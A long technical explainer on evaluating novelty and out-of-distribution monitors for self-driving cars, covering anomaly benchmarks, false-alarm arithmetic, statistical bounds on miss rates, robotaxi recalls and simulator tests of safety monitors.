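Anomalies usually cover so few pixels that AUROC is not very informative, so most of these tests use average precision. Its chance level varies a lot between datasets. Random scores would get about 14% on RoadAnomaly21, where the anomalies are large, but only 0.3% on RoadObstacle21. FPR95 here is the share of normal pixels wrongly flagged as anomalous when the threshold catches 95% of anomalous pixels.

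Large objects dominate both measures. Suppose a sofa covers 9,900 pixels and a brick covers 100. A monitor that finds only the sofa catches 99% of the anomalous pixels but misses half of the obstacles. Chan and colleagues therefore also count connected regions. For a true region *k*, let *P* be all the predicted regions that touch it, and let *A* be the pixels that belong to other true regions. The overlap is

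sIoU(*k*) = |*k* ∩ *P*| / |(*k* ∪ *P*) \ *A*|

The monitor has found *k* if this value exceeds a threshold τ. Leaving out *A* avoids penalising a prediction for joining two neighbouring obstacles. A predicted region is a false alarm if the anomalous share of its area is τ or less. The final score is F1, computed from the numbers of found regions, missed regions and false alarms, and averaged over values of τ from 0.25 to 0.75.

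In Chan and colleagues' 2021 results, Mahalanobis distance had an average precision of 20.0% on RoadAnomaly21, not far above chance. At τ = 0.5, it found 21 of the 262 regions and raised 1,478 false alarms. The best method, which had trained on collected outliers, reached 85.5% and found 147 regions, with 421 false alarms. Chan and colleagues suggest that methods based on the statistics of Cityscapes perform worse when the roads themselves look different from those in Cityscapes.

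Newer methods do better. *Vision-Language Feature Alignment for Road Anomaly Segmentation* (2026) raised average precision on the Fishyscapes version of Lost and Found from 46.0% to 69.5%, but AUROC only from 93.6% to 96.0%. *Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving* (2026) uses text prompts for out-of-distribution objects and reports an average precision of 75.0% on the same benchmark and 92.8% on RoadAnomaly21, with an FPR95 of 2.9% on the latter.

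Even at an FPR95 of 2.9%, a detector wrongly flags about 49,000 pixels in a 1920 by 1080 frame where 82% of the pixels are normal. Together, they would fill a square about 220 pixels wide. If they form a single patch on the road ahead, the car may brake unnecessarily.

Delić, Runtas and colleagues (2026), in *SAFe*, claim the best results so far on RoadObstacle21. Their method works like this:

1. Two frozen DINOv3 networks compute feature vectors for small patches of the image.
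2. Normalizing flows, trained on Cityscapes features and class labels, estimate how likely each vector is.
3. SAM3, a pretrained network that outlines objects, divides the image into segments, and the method averages the novelty scores within each segment.
4. SAM3 also looks for areas that match the words "road", "sidewalk", "terrain", "vegetation" and "sky". The method sets the novelty score there to the lowest value in the image.

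The last step removes false alarms from things like drawings on the road surface. It could also remove a true alarm for a sheet of ice or a deep hole if SAM3 outlines it as "road". Obstacle datasets would not reveal this error, because their anomalies are objects standing on the road.

### Laser scanners and video

Many self-driving cars also carry a laser scanner (LiDAR), which measures the distance to points around the car. Nekrasov and colleagues built STU to test whether a monitor can find strange objects in these measurements. They recorded 70 sequences with anomalies from a vehicle with a 128-beam scanner and eight cameras. Two of these show objects they came across on public roads, and they staged the other 68. For the staged sequences, two spotters watched a quiet road while a third person put out objects such as buckets, chairs and surfboards, and a driver passed the objects at no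 more than 50 km/h.

A typical anomaly consists of fewer than 50 laser points per scan. *ReinSeg* (2026) counts 87,499 anomalous points among the 193,879,969 in STU's validation scans, or about one in 2,200. When anomalies are this rare, a detector can have a high AUROC and still be useless as an alarm. *Relative Energy Learning for LiDAR Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) lists an ensemble of networks with an AUROC of 90.9% but an average precision of 6.9%. The ensemble's FPR95 is 37.3%, so catching 95% of the anomalous points would mean flagging about 72 million normal ones, or roughly 870 for every anomalous point caught.

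Researchers also score whole objects on STU, as *Neural Distribution Prior for LiDAR Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) describes. The ensemble found only 17.7% of the anomalous objects but outlined those fairly well.

*ReinSeg* also avoids the problem with the pooled BDD100k score. It computes average precision separately for each of the 19 validation sequences, so one long sequence cannot dominate the average change.

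The STU tests cover only the nearest 50 metres, because the older dataset used for training has no labels beyond that. At 50 km/h, a car covers this distance in 3.6 seconds. At 130 km/h it takes 1.4 seconds, which is far too little time to stop. Nekrasov and colleagues labelled anomalies up to 150 metres away, so later tests could extend the range.

With video sequences, researchers can also test how early a monitor detects an object and whether it keeps flagging the object as the car approaches. *A Dataset for Semantic Segmentation in the Presence of Unknowns* (2025) provides separate test sets for still images and video.

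### Familiar objects behaving strangely

Nekrasov and colleagues deliberately left out collisions and unexpected behaviour by other drivers. In most of the pixel tests, a monitor that flagged these events would lose points. Chan and colleagues define an anomaly as an object that fits none of the training classes. A car coming towards the camera in the wrong lane is still a car, so its pixels count as normal and flagging them is a false alarm. Their obstacle test is meant to include familiar objects in the road, but they chose only obstacles that also count as unknown. They warn that their benchmark cannot certify a system for real roads, and that their datasets are far too small to represent every kind of anomaly.

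| Kind of test | What it covers | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Withheld weather or time of day (BDD100k) | Changes to the whole image, with many real frames | Small objects, and conditions that the cars never recorded |
| Withheld class (pedestrians in BDD10k) | A real road user that is new to the monitor | Objects without a label, and familiar road users behaving strangely |
| Synthetic weather (Foggy Cityscapes) | Known amounts of fog, rain or flare in the same scenes | Side effects of real weather, such as wet roads |
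| Pasted objects (Fishyscapes Static) | New objects in otherwise unchanged scenes | Realistic light, size and camera effects |
| Staged obstacles (Lost and Found, RoadObstacle21) | Real, often small objects on the road | Crashes, moving hazards and strange driving |
| Photographs from the web (RoadAnomaly21) | Many kinds of object in many places | The car's own camera, and the seconds before the picture |
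| Objects from driving datasets (CODA) | Things that cars met in ordinary traffic | A guarantee that the training data lacked them |
| Laser-scanner sequences (STU) | Shape, distance and repeated views of an object | Anything beyond 50 metres, collisions and unexpected driver behaviour |

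## What can a benchmark say about situations that are rare on the road?

Ranjbar and colleagues' monitor distinguished night frames from clear daytime ones with an AUROC of 80.4%. Night is common, but even if a rare hazard were just as easy to recognise, we couldn't tell from the AUROC alone how often the monitor would catch it or how many false alarms it would raise.

### From AUROC to false alarms

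Getting from AUROC to alarm rates requires an assumption about the scores. Assume that they follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 0 for normal frames and on *d* for novel ones. The difference between a novel and a normal score then has mean *d* and standard deviation √2, so

AUROC = Φ(*d*/√2)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For an AUROC of 80.4%, *d* is 1.21. With the threshold at *t*, the two rates are

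FPR = 1 − Φ(*t*)  and  TPR = 1 − Φ(*t* − 1.21)

At a threshold of 2.33, the monitor has an FPR of 1% and catches 13% of novel frames. Catching 95% of them would require lowering the threshold to −0.43, which is below the average normal frame's score, so the monitor would also flag 67% of normal frames. Ranjbar and colleagues published only the AUROC for this test, so the real rates could be better or worse.

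Now put the monitor in a car whose camera takes ten frames a second, or 36,000 an hour, and suppose that one frame in 100,000 is novel. If π is this base rate, the share of alarms that are real is

precision = π·TPR / (π·TPR + (1 − π)·FPR)

| FPR | Novel frames caught | False alarms per hour | False alarms for each real one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 67% | 95% | 24,000 | 70,000 |
| 10% | 47% | 3,600 | 21,000 |
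| 1% | 13% | 360 | 7,600 |
| 0.1% | 3% | 36 | 3,300 |
| 0.01% | 0.6% | 3.6 | 1,600 |

Nearly every alarm is false at every threshold in the table. A stricter threshold improves the ratio slowly, while the share of novel frames caught falls quickly. For half the alarms to be real, TPR would have to be 100,000 times FPR. On these curves that happens about ten standard deviations above the normal mean, where the monitor would catch practically nothing. (Nobody should trust a bell curve that far from its centre, but a slightly different curve would not rescue the monitor.)

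A usable detector has to be much better than this. At an FPR of one in 100,000, or about one false alarm every three hours, a detector with an AUROC of 99% would catch 16% of novel frames under the same assumptions, and one with 99.9% would catch 54%. A difference of less than one percentage point in AUROC can therefore mean three times as many hazards caught. Hodge and colleagues recommend that engineers specify a detector by its FPR at a given TPR instead of asking for a robust one.

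The usual test sets are too small to check an FPR that low. The BDD100k test had 1,764 normal frames. Even if a monitor raised no false alarms on them, its true FPR could still be 0.17% (by a formula below), or about 61 false alarms an hour.

### Why extra frames help so little

These calculations treat every frame as a separate event, but at ten frames a second, neighbouring frames are nearly identical. A low sun that triggers a false alarm will probably keep triggering it for several seconds. If each false alarm lasts five seconds, or 50 frames, 360 flagged frames an hour amount to about seven interruptions.

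Real hazards also last for several frames, so the ratio of real to false interruptions stays poor. If a hazard is in view for 50 frames, a base rate of one frame in 100,000 means one hazard every 139 hours. In that time the monitor produces about 1,000 false interruptions, so even if it caught every hazard, only about one interruption in 1,000 would be for a real hazard.

Engineers can require several flagged frames in a row before the car reacts. If frames were independent, an FPR of 1% would produce three false flags in a row in one of every million three-frame sequences. But if a false flag is followed by another in the next frame 90% of the time, the rate is 0.01 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.81%, only slightly below the 1% rate for a single frame.

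Averaging the scores of *n* frames has the same limitation. If the random variation in any two of those scores has correlation ρ, averaging multiplies *d* by

√(*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ))

Ten independent frames would raise AUROC from 80.4% to 99.7%, but ten frames with a correlation of 0.9 would raise it only to 81.5%, and more frames would never take it past 82%. An approaching object grows in the image, so later frames add some information. A second sensor might add more, if the same glare or fog doesn't cause errors in both.

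### How many situations a low miss rate requires

Suppose a monitor faces *n* independent novel situations and misses none. If its true miss rate were *p*, the chance of such a clean result would be (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To rule out a miss rate of *p* or more with 95% confidence, this chance has to be 5% or less, so

*n* ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*)

For *p* = 1%, this gives 299 situations. For small *p*, the number is close to 3/*p*, so a limit of 0.1% requires about 3,000. For a 1% limit, one miss raises the number from 299 to 473, and two misses raise it to 628.

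Fifty frames of one ladder are not fifty independent examples. If the monitor misses the ladder in one frame, because of its colour or the light behind it, it will probably miss it in the next. A ten-minute drive yields 6,000 frames, but if the correlation between misses averages only 0.1, the formula above implies that these carry as much information about the miss rate as ten independent frames.

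The table applies the bound to three of the driving datasets from the previous section, counting each scene, sequence or photograph as one situation.

| Test set | Separate situations | Highest miss rate still possible after a perfect result |
|---|---|---|
| Lost and Found | 13 scenes | 21% |
| STU | 70 sequences | 4.2% |
| RoadAnomaly21 | 100 photographs | 3.0% |

Counting all 1,203 Lost and Found images as independent would give a bound of 0.25% instead of 21%. Even the figures in the table are optimistic, because one team staged most of the STU sequences with the same vehicle. The bound also covers only situations like those in the sample, so a test with no misses on 300 buckets and chairs gives no bound for a fallen power line.

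Cars that run the same software are not independent either. *Can Computer Drivers Act Like Humans in an Emergency?*, by the self-driving safety engineer Philip Koopman, considers a fleet in which 98% of cars can cope when all the traffic lights fail. In a fleet of 1,000, that leaves 20 cars in trouble at the same moment. *Why Did Waymo Recall 3,800 Robotaxis?* (IBTimes UK, 2026) reports a similar event in San Francisco in December 2025, when robotaxis stopped in traffic during a power cut and caused gridlock. For estimating how well a monitor copes with power cuts, one that affects 1,000 cars at once is closer to one situation than to 1,000.

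### The mileage argument

Safety engineers apply the same formula to whole vehicles. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND, treat every mile as a trial. If *R* is the probability of driving one mile without a failure and *C* is the desired confidence, the number of failure-free miles needed is

*n* = ln(1 − *C*) / ln(*R*)

The United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that a driverless fleet does no worse, the fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. Kalra and Paddock also calculate that measuring a death rate near the human one to within 20% would require about 96 deaths, or 8.8 billion miles, which would take the same hundred cars some 400 years. Injuries are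 more common, at 77 per 100 million miles, so the first kind of test would need only about 4 million injury-free miles.

*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that estimates of this kind from RAND, Mobileye and Volvo rely on a bell-curve approximation that is inaccurate for small numbers of crashes. This has little effect on the two RAND figures above, because the 275 million miles come from the exact formula and the other figure is based on 96 deaths, enough for the approximation to work well.

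The claim that nobody could drive that far is less convincing now. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, told IBTimes UK that it provides over half a million trips a week. Assuming an average trip of five miles, the fleet would cover 275 million miles in about two years. But it would be carrying paying passengers, and Kalra and Paddock were asking what developers could prove before release. The formula also assumes that *R* stays constant, but Waymo updates its software along the way, which could change *R*.

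Ranjbar and colleagues use the mileage argument to motivate their monitor, citing a 2016 paper by Koopman and Wagner on testing autonomous vehicles. If engineers cannot test a car against every unexpected situation in advance, a monitor might catch such situations as they occur. Ranjbar makes the same case in his doctoral thesis, *Towards Safe Autonomous Driving* (2021), and adds that the monitor does not provide complete safety assurance.

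But engineers also have to test the monitor, and in ordinary driving this takes about as many miles as testing the whole car. Suppose a car meets a dangerous surprise once every million miles, and the monitor is supposed to catch at least 90% of these surprises. Confirming this with 95% confidence takes 29 surprises without a miss, or about 29 million miles. Showing with the same confidence that the whole car mishandles less than one surprise per 10 million miles takes about 30 million miles without a failure. A monitor shortens the testing only if engineers can stage surprises instead of waiting for them.

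### Surprises that somebody thought of or found

Benchmark designers can include only anomalies they thought of, such as a surfboard on a quiet road, or found, such as an odd vehicle in a web photograph. Dangerous situations are hard to collect, so a benchmark may be least likely to include the ones that matter most.

Suppose the kinds of anomaly in a benchmark account for a share *w* of the surprises on real roads. If the monitor misses a share *m*₁ of those kinds and *m*₂ of all other kinds, its overall miss rate is

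*w*·*m*₁ + (1 − *w*)·*m*₂

A benchmark measures only *m*₁, the monitor's miss rate on the kinds of rare situations the benchmark covers. Nobody knows *w*, the share of all rare situations that are of those kinds. If *w* were 60% and *m*₁ were 1%, the overall miss rate could be anywhere from 0.6% to 40.6%, depending on how many of the other situations the monitor misses. Adding more images of the same kinds would make the estimate of *m*₁ more precise but wouldn't narrow this range.

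The possible size of *w* depends on how many kinds of surprise there are. In slides for a NASA workshop, Koopman (2018) compares two imaginary worlds. In both, a car meets an unsafe surprise once every million miles, and engineers drive a billion miles and fix every one they find.

- In the first world there are 100 kinds of surprise, each occurring once every 100 million miles. The engineers see each kind about ten times and, with luck, fix them all.
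- In the second there are 100,000 kinds, each occurring once every 100 billion miles. The engineers see about 1% of the kinds. After they fix these, the average distance between surprises rises from 1 million miles to 1.01 million.

The engineers see about 1,000 surprises in either world, so they need to look at how many are repeats to work out which world they are in. The Good–Turing estimate divides the number of kinds seen exactly once by the total number of surprises to estimate the chance that the next surprise will be of a new kind. It is almost zero in the first world and 99% in the second, where about 990 of the 1,000 surprises are one-offs. A company with good records of its surprises could do this calculation, although the answer depends on what it counts as the same kind.

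Real roads may resemble the second world. *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) warns that such a distribution could defeat the simple cycle of driving, failing and fixing. Liu and Feng (2022), in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, write that the supply of unlikely but dangerous scenarios seems endless even after millions of test miles, and that the field has no rigorous definition of the problem. Koopman's own slides put a question mark after "Heavy Tail Distribution", which seems right because nobody has counted the kinds of rare situations.

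Each way of widening the selection leaves gaps. Engineers can search driving logs for strange frames, but if they use a novelty monitor for the search, the resulting collection contains only what that monitor flagged, so it would be a poor test of the same monitor. Hodge and colleagues list generative networks that produce artificial anomalies. These anomalies can be varied and easy to produce, but a generator's training images limit what it can create.

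Simulation can make dangerous events easier to study. Sinha, O'Kelly and colleagues use a rare-event method to estimate the probability of such events in *Neural Bridge Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*. Methods of this type generally steer the simulator towards danger and then correct the estimate for that steering. If one run in ten gets close to a crash, and one in ten of those gets closer still, six such steps reach a one-in-a-million event without millions of runs. This works well for rare combinations of things the simulator already contains, such as a late merge in front of a braking truck, but it cannot estimate the probability of an object that nobody has put into the simulator.

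### What was rare in three robotaxi failures?

Koopman, in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, defines an edge case as anything that is missing or under-represented in the training data. It may be a rare object or event, a rare combination of ordinary things, or a common thing that the training environment happened to lack. Two of his examples contain only familiar objects. In the first, a pedestrian rests a hand on the pole of a stop sign, and a car should drive on once the pedestrian has crossed. In the second, a construction worker holds a stop sign on a pole, and the car should wait until the worker turns the sign round.

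He also describes a car that was trained on dry and wet roads and then encounters a damp one. In feature space, the damp road could lie between the two groups. The monitor's single mean direction could lie there too, so the damp road could get a lower novelty score than either familiar condition.

Three Waymo failures from 2025 and 2026 show how much these distinctions matter. The reports describe what the cars did, but not what their networks perceived or were trained on, so any diagnosis is partly a guess.

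On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car drove into a flooded section of road with a 40 mph speed limit. The company recalled 3,791 vehicles (Fox Business, 2026, *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue*). Deep water on a fast road is unusual enough that a designer might put it in a benchmark. But according to IBTimes UK, the software had recognised the hazard and slowed the car before letting it drive in. This would have counted as a success on a novelty benchmark, because the failure came after the detection.

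Waymo robotaxis in Atlanta and Austin drove past stopped school buses with red lights flashing and stop arms out. Waymo finished updating its fleet in November 2025. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, later opened an investigation into whether the update had worked, because most of the incidents came after it (Engadget, 2026, *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*). School buses are common in American cities, so a novelty monitor trained on ordinary traffic should accept them, and one that flagged every bus would be a nuisance. The cars failed in how they behaved around a familiar object, which the benchmarks in the previous section do not test.

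**Motorway roadworks.** In April and May 2026, six Waymo cars in Phoenix passed ramp-closure signs and entered construction zones, and seven in the San Francisco area drove into lanes with active construction. Waymo recalled nearly 3,900 cars, according to the CBS News report *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*. Cones, signs and lanes are all common, so their arrangement was probably the rare part. Of the three cases, this is the most promising for a novelty monitor, and some of the frames that the Ranjbar monitor rated least likely did show roadworks. But according to the recall notice, the software may have either failed to recognise the construction zone or put too much weight on avoiding other hazards. An alarm about an unfamiliar scene would address the first cause more directly than the second.

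Of the three incidents, only the flood involved something most people would call rare, and the car had already detected it. Three incidents are far too few to estimate how often novelty causes robotaxi failures. They are also a selected sample, because we know about them only through the cars visibly doing the wrong thing. If a monitor or a cautious planner had handled a strange object safely, there would have been no recall to report.

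The roadworks also show why novelty monitors remain attractive. Robotaxi companies rely on remote staff to help with confusing situations, but Koopman points out that the car must first detect that it needs help. He considers this problem far from solved, because machine-learning systems tend to be overconfident in unfamiliar conditions. A monitor that recognised even some of these situations would be valuable, as long as it did not overwhelm the staff with false alarms.

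### What benchmarks do well

Rejecting a monitor takes much less evidence than approving one. If a monitor misses 10 of 20 independent obstacles, its miss rate on such obstacles is at least 30% with 95% confidence. Twenty obstacles can therefore be enough to rule out a weak detector, whereas showing with the same confidence that the miss rate is below 1% takes about 300 without a miss. The energy score, for example, has an AUROC of 50% on Lost and Found, which is no better than chance. This is enough to conclude that it should not be the only safeguard, even without knowing how often lost cargo appears on German roads.

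Comparing two detectors also takes few examples if both are tested on the same situations. Suppose that at equal false-alarm rates they disagree on 18 obstacles, with detector A catching 15 that B misses and B catching 3 that A misses. If they were equally good, each disagreement would be equally likely to favor either one, and a split at least this uneven would occur less than 1% of the time. Detector A is very probably better on obstacles of this kind. It might still be worse on other kinds, as the reversals between CIFAR-10 and factory defects showed.

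Tests can also reveal blind spots that engineers would not have guessed. Koopman's team found that an early perception system had trouble detecting people in bright yellow high-visibility clothing, apparently because its training data included neither rain nor construction zones. Once engineers know about such a gap, they can collect examples, retrain the network and repeat the test.

Repeating the test matters because a fix may fail. Koopman suspects that finding the right training data is especially hard for systems that learn the whole driving task at once. A fleet must drive many miles to show whether an update has reduced a rare failure, but engineers can rerun a fixed set of recorded scenes after every update. For the school buses, such a set could show before release whether the new software still missed any of the recorded stop arms, but not whether the car would stop for them.

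## How should a monitor be tested as part of a vehicle?

A test on recorded images can show whether a monitor raises an alarm, but a passenger's safety also depends on what the vehicle does next. The alarm may come too late for the car to stop, or the braking may cause a crash. In their 2024 survey, Ferreira and colleagues describe a more direct test, which runs the same simulated scenarios with and without the monitor and counts the accidents the monitor prevented and its unnecessary interventions.

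### Safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost

Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, define three measures for this comparison. They give each situation a safety score *S*, which is high if the vehicle stays safe afterwards, and a mission score *M*, which is high if it makes progress. Averaged over all situations, the measures are

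safety gain = *S*(with monitor) − *S*(without monitor)

residual hazard = *S*(perfect network) − *S*(with monitor)

availability cost = *M*(without monitor) − *M*(with monitor)

The first two add up to the hazard of the vehicle without a monitor.

The ten drives below are invented. A drive gets a safety score of 1 if the vehicle doesn't crash and a mission score of 1 if it completes the trip. Each score is otherwise 0.

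| Drive | Without the monitor | Monitor | With the monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | Arrives safely | No alarm | Arrives safely |
| 6 | Arrives safely | False alarm | Stops safely |
| 7 | Arrives safely | False alarm | Brakes hard, and the car behind hits it |
| 8 and 9 | Crashes | Alarm in time | Stops safely |
| 10 | Crashes | Alarm too late | Crashes |

In ten trips, the car crashes three times without the monitor and twice with it, so the safety gain is 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1 and the residual hazard is 0.2. It completes seven trips without the monitor and five with it, so the availability cost is 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2.

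As a shortcut, researchers who have only labelled images often divide the numbers of correct alarms, missed errors and false alarms by the number of images. In the example, the monitor raised an alarm on all three dangerous drives, so this method gives a safety gain of 0.3 and no residual hazard. It does not account for the late alarm or the rear-end crash.

Guerin and colleagues found a similar gap using CARLA, a driving simulator. In their scenario, a pedestrian steps out from between parked cars, and the car brakes if its network detects a person in the area ahead. The monitor stops the car if the image has too little contrast or if detections change implausibly between frames. They ran the scenario 53 times with disturbances such as smoke, sun flare and sensor faults.

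| What they counted | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection errors in single images | 0.187 | 0.060 | 0.065 |
| Crashes and driving time | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.800 |

The monitor removed three quarters of the hazard with little downside when judged on single images. In the actual drives, it prevented only about four of eight crashes, and the car lost 80% of its driving time. One reason the car lost so much time is that any alarm ended the run, even a false one near the start. A car that could check the scene and continue would lose less. But the simulated car stopped instantly, so a real one might avoid fewer crashes.

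### Setting a threshold from normal data

Before a monitor can control anything, engineers have to choose its threshold, usually from normal data alone. Stocco, Weiss and colleagues (2019), in *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems*, describe one way of doing this for SelfOracle, a monitor that scores camera images by how badly an autoencoder rebuilds them. They fit a gamma distribution, a skewed curve for positive numbers, to the scores from normal driving. If *F* is its cumulative distribution and ε is the acceptable false alarm rate, the threshold is

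θ = *F*⁻¹(1 − ε)

In their example, the fitted curve has shape 15 and rate 392, so the average score is 15/392, or about 0.038. For an ε of 1%, the threshold is about 0.065.

This method depends on the tail of the curve, where there are few data to check the fit. On ordinary sunny laps, the version with a variational autoencoder had a false alarm rate of 4.6% when the target was 5%, but only 0.2% when the target was 1%. A rate that far below the target means the threshold is higher than intended, so the monitor also misses more hazards.

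Conformal calibration avoids fitting a curve:

1. Hold out *n* normal images from training and compute their scores.
2. For a new image, count the held-out scores that are at least as high as its own, add 1 and divide by *n* + 1. Call the result *p*.
3. Raise an alarm if *p* is at most ε.

With 99 held-out images and an ε of 5%, the monitor raises an alarm if the new score is among the top five of the 100. Suppose the new image is normal and *exchangeable* with the others, meaning every ordering of the 100 images is equally likely. Its score is then equally likely to have any rank, so the chance of a false alarm is 5%.

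The guarantee covers only false alarms, not how many novel images the monitor catches. A monitor that scored images at random would satisfy it while catching only 5% of novel images. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) notes that how well a monitor flags outliers depends on the score. An alarm also doesn't prove that the input is novel. According to *Real-time Out-of-distribution Detection in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020), the input may be a rare example from the same distribution as the training data.

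The 5% is also an average over all the calibration sets that engineers might have collected. *Multiple Testing Framework for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) points out that it may not hold for the set they have. With 99 calibration images, about one set in 20 produces an actual false alarm rate of 9% or more. With 9,999 images, the rate typically stays within a few tenths of a point of 5%. A target of one false alarm in 100,000 frames requires at least 99,999 held-out frames, because *p* cannot be smaller than 1/(*n* + 1).

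Neighbouring video frames are not exchangeable with frames from other drives, so a long recording does not solve the problem. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) therefore calibrates on whole trajectories. A simple version for a car would set the alarm threshold using the highest score from each normal drive, to limit the chance that a new normal drive contains any false alarm. Limiting that chance to 5% requires at least 19 calibration drives, and 1% requires at least 99.

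### When the weather changes

Exchangeability also fails when conditions change. Suppose normal scores follow a bell curve and the threshold lets 95% of them pass. If rain raises every score by one standard deviation, the same threshold gives a false alarm rate of 26% instead of 5%.

SelfOracle's false alarm rate rose in much the same way when Stocco and colleagues added darkness, rain, snow and fog. They calculated the rate only from stretches of driving that did not lead to a crash or a departure from the road. With a target of 5%, the rate rose from 4.6% on sunny laps to 11.9% in the other conditions. With a target of 1%, it rose from 0.2% to 5.2%.

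*Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) describes weighting the calibration data to correct for such a shift, which requires some knowledge of how the new conditions differ from the old. Engineers could also calibrate a separate threshold for rain. This would restore the false alarm rate on rainy days, but the higher threshold would make the monitor less sensitive to strange objects in the rain.

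### How much time an alarm leaves

SelfOracle averages its scores over several frames so that one odd image does not stop the car. The cost is a delay. Suppose the monitor averages ten frames at ten frames a second, the normal score is 0.038, the threshold is 0.065, and a strange object raises the score to 0.100. After *j* frames with the object, the average is

0.038 + 0.0062 *j*

The monitor's score passes the threshold at the fifth frame instead of the first. At 50 km/h, the car travels another 5.6 metres during this delay. An object visible for only four frames never sets off the alarm.

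The distance a car needs to stop is

*vt* + *v*² / (2*a*)

where *v* is its speed, *t* is the time before the brakes act, and *a* is the deceleration. With a firm deceleration of 7 m/s² and a delay of one second, a car needs 28 metres at 50 km/h and 83 metres at 100 km/h. At the higher speed, braking alone takes 55 metres, more than the 50-metre range of the STU laser-scanner tests. If the fallback is a human driver, *t* also includes the time the person needs to look up, understand the scene and take over.

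### When braking is dangerous

Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, note that hard braking after a false alarm can lead to a rear-end crash, which they call a frequent event in road tests of some autonomous vehicles. Whether to brake therefore depends on how often the alarms are right. Let *q* be the share of alarms that are real, *g* the reduction in crash risk when the car brakes for a real hazard, and *b* the chance that braking itself causes an equally serious crash. Braking helps only if

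*qg* > *b*

In the previous section's example, about one interruption in 1,000 was for a real hazard. If braking for a real hazard lowers the crash risk by 50 percentage points, hard braking is worthwhile only if it causes fewer than one crash in 2,000 stops. Slowing gently has a smaller *b* and shortens the stopping distance if the hazard is real. Pomerleau's vehicle did something like this in 1992, driving more slowly on roads that its network reconstructed poorly.

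An overcautious monitor can reduce safety, for example during an emergency landing. Guerin and colleagues tested a drone that has lost track of its position and must choose a landing site from a camera image. A monitor re-examines each site at higher resolution and rejects any that seem to contain a road or a building. If it rejects every site, the drone stops its motors and opens a parachute wherever it is.

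The researchers measured a safety gain of 0.805 and a residual hazard of 0.195 when they scored each site separately. When they scored the place where the drone would come down, the safety gain was 0.108 and the residual hazard was 0.212, so the monitor removed only about a third of the hazard. An evaluation that treats false alarms purely as an inconvenience would miss the danger that rejecting a good site can leave the drone with no good site.

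### Predicting crashes in a simulator

Stocco and colleagues tested whether SelfOracle could warn of crashes and departures from the road. They trained three driving networks in sunshine, then ran each on three simulated tracks under eight conditions, making 72 two-lap simulations. The bad weather and darkness came and went on a 60-second cycle. An alarm counted as a success if it came within a window of about three seconds that ended more than four seconds before the failure.

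| Target false alarm rate | Failures predicted | False alarms in changed conditions | Alarms that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 405 of 526 (77%) | 1,027 | 28% |
| 1% | 294 of 526 (56%) | 619 | 32% |

The paper's introduction reports the 77% alongside a false alarm rate of 1% in normal conditions, but its detailed results put that rate at 4.6% for the same threshold.

SelfOracle could predict failures up to six seconds ahead with little loss of accuracy. But the weather got worse gradually during the tests, and Stocco and colleagues acknowledge that the images were already fairly unusual long before the car left the road, so an early alarm may have been a response to the rain, whether or not a crash was coming.

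In *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification*, Grewal, Tonella and Stocco (2024) compared SelfOracle with an ensemble on 265 driving failures. Some of these failures were by deliberately faulty driving networks in ordinary sunshine, so bad driving did not always coincide with bad weather. The ensemble is a group of driving networks trained from different random starting points, and its score is how much they disagree about the steering angle. The table shows the percentage of failures that each monitor predicted. "All tests" is the average over extreme weather, moderate weather and faulty networks.

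| Seconds before failure | SelfOracle, all tests | Five-network ensemble, all tests | SelfOracle, faulty networks | Five-network ensemble, faulty networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94 | 100 | 82 | 100 |
| 2 | 79 | 97 | 49 | 96 |
| 3 | 64 | 84 | 41 | 81 |

The last row matters most, because earlier work in the same simulator suggested that three seconds is enough to avoid a failure at 30 mph. Three seconds ahead, SelfOracle predicted fewer than half of the failures by faulty networks. A novelty monitor is likely to miss such failures, because a sunny road looks familiar however badly the network drives. SelfOracle may do better at one second because the view becomes unusual as the car drifts towards the edge of the road.

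The ensemble was also faster than SelfOracle, taking 2.5 milliseconds per image compared with 12.8. However, Grewal and colleagues used the threshold that worked best for each method, which engineers would not know in advance. They also appear to have run newly trained ensembles on existing recordings, so the networks in the ensemble were not the ones driving when the car crashed.

Neither study let an alarm control the car, so the results show how often a warning came early enough to be useful, but not how many crashes the vehicle's fallback would have prevented or caused.

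### Retraining the driver can weaken the monitor

It is tempting to test the driving network and the monitor separately. If a network causes hazards at a known rate, and the monitor prevents a known share of the resulting crashes (its *coverage*), then

crash rate = crash rate without the monitor × (1 − coverage)

Terrosi and colleagues showed that coverage can change when engineers retrain the network, even if the monitor stays the same. They saved a driving network at five stages of training and ran each version through 2,400 scenarios in CARLA. Their monitor used a laser scanner to measure the distance and speed of objects ahead, and it braked if a crash was imminent. It was not a novelty detector.

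They first recorded each drive without the monitor. If the car crashed, they replayed the drive with emergency braking available for the last two seconds. These are the results for the second and fifth versions.

| Traffic | Version | Crashes per km, no monitor | Coverage | Crashes per km, with monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Second | 0.50 | 76% | 0.120 |
| Normal | Fifth | 0.29 | 57% | 0.125 |
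| Twice as many vehicles | Second | 0.69 | 75% | 0.173 |
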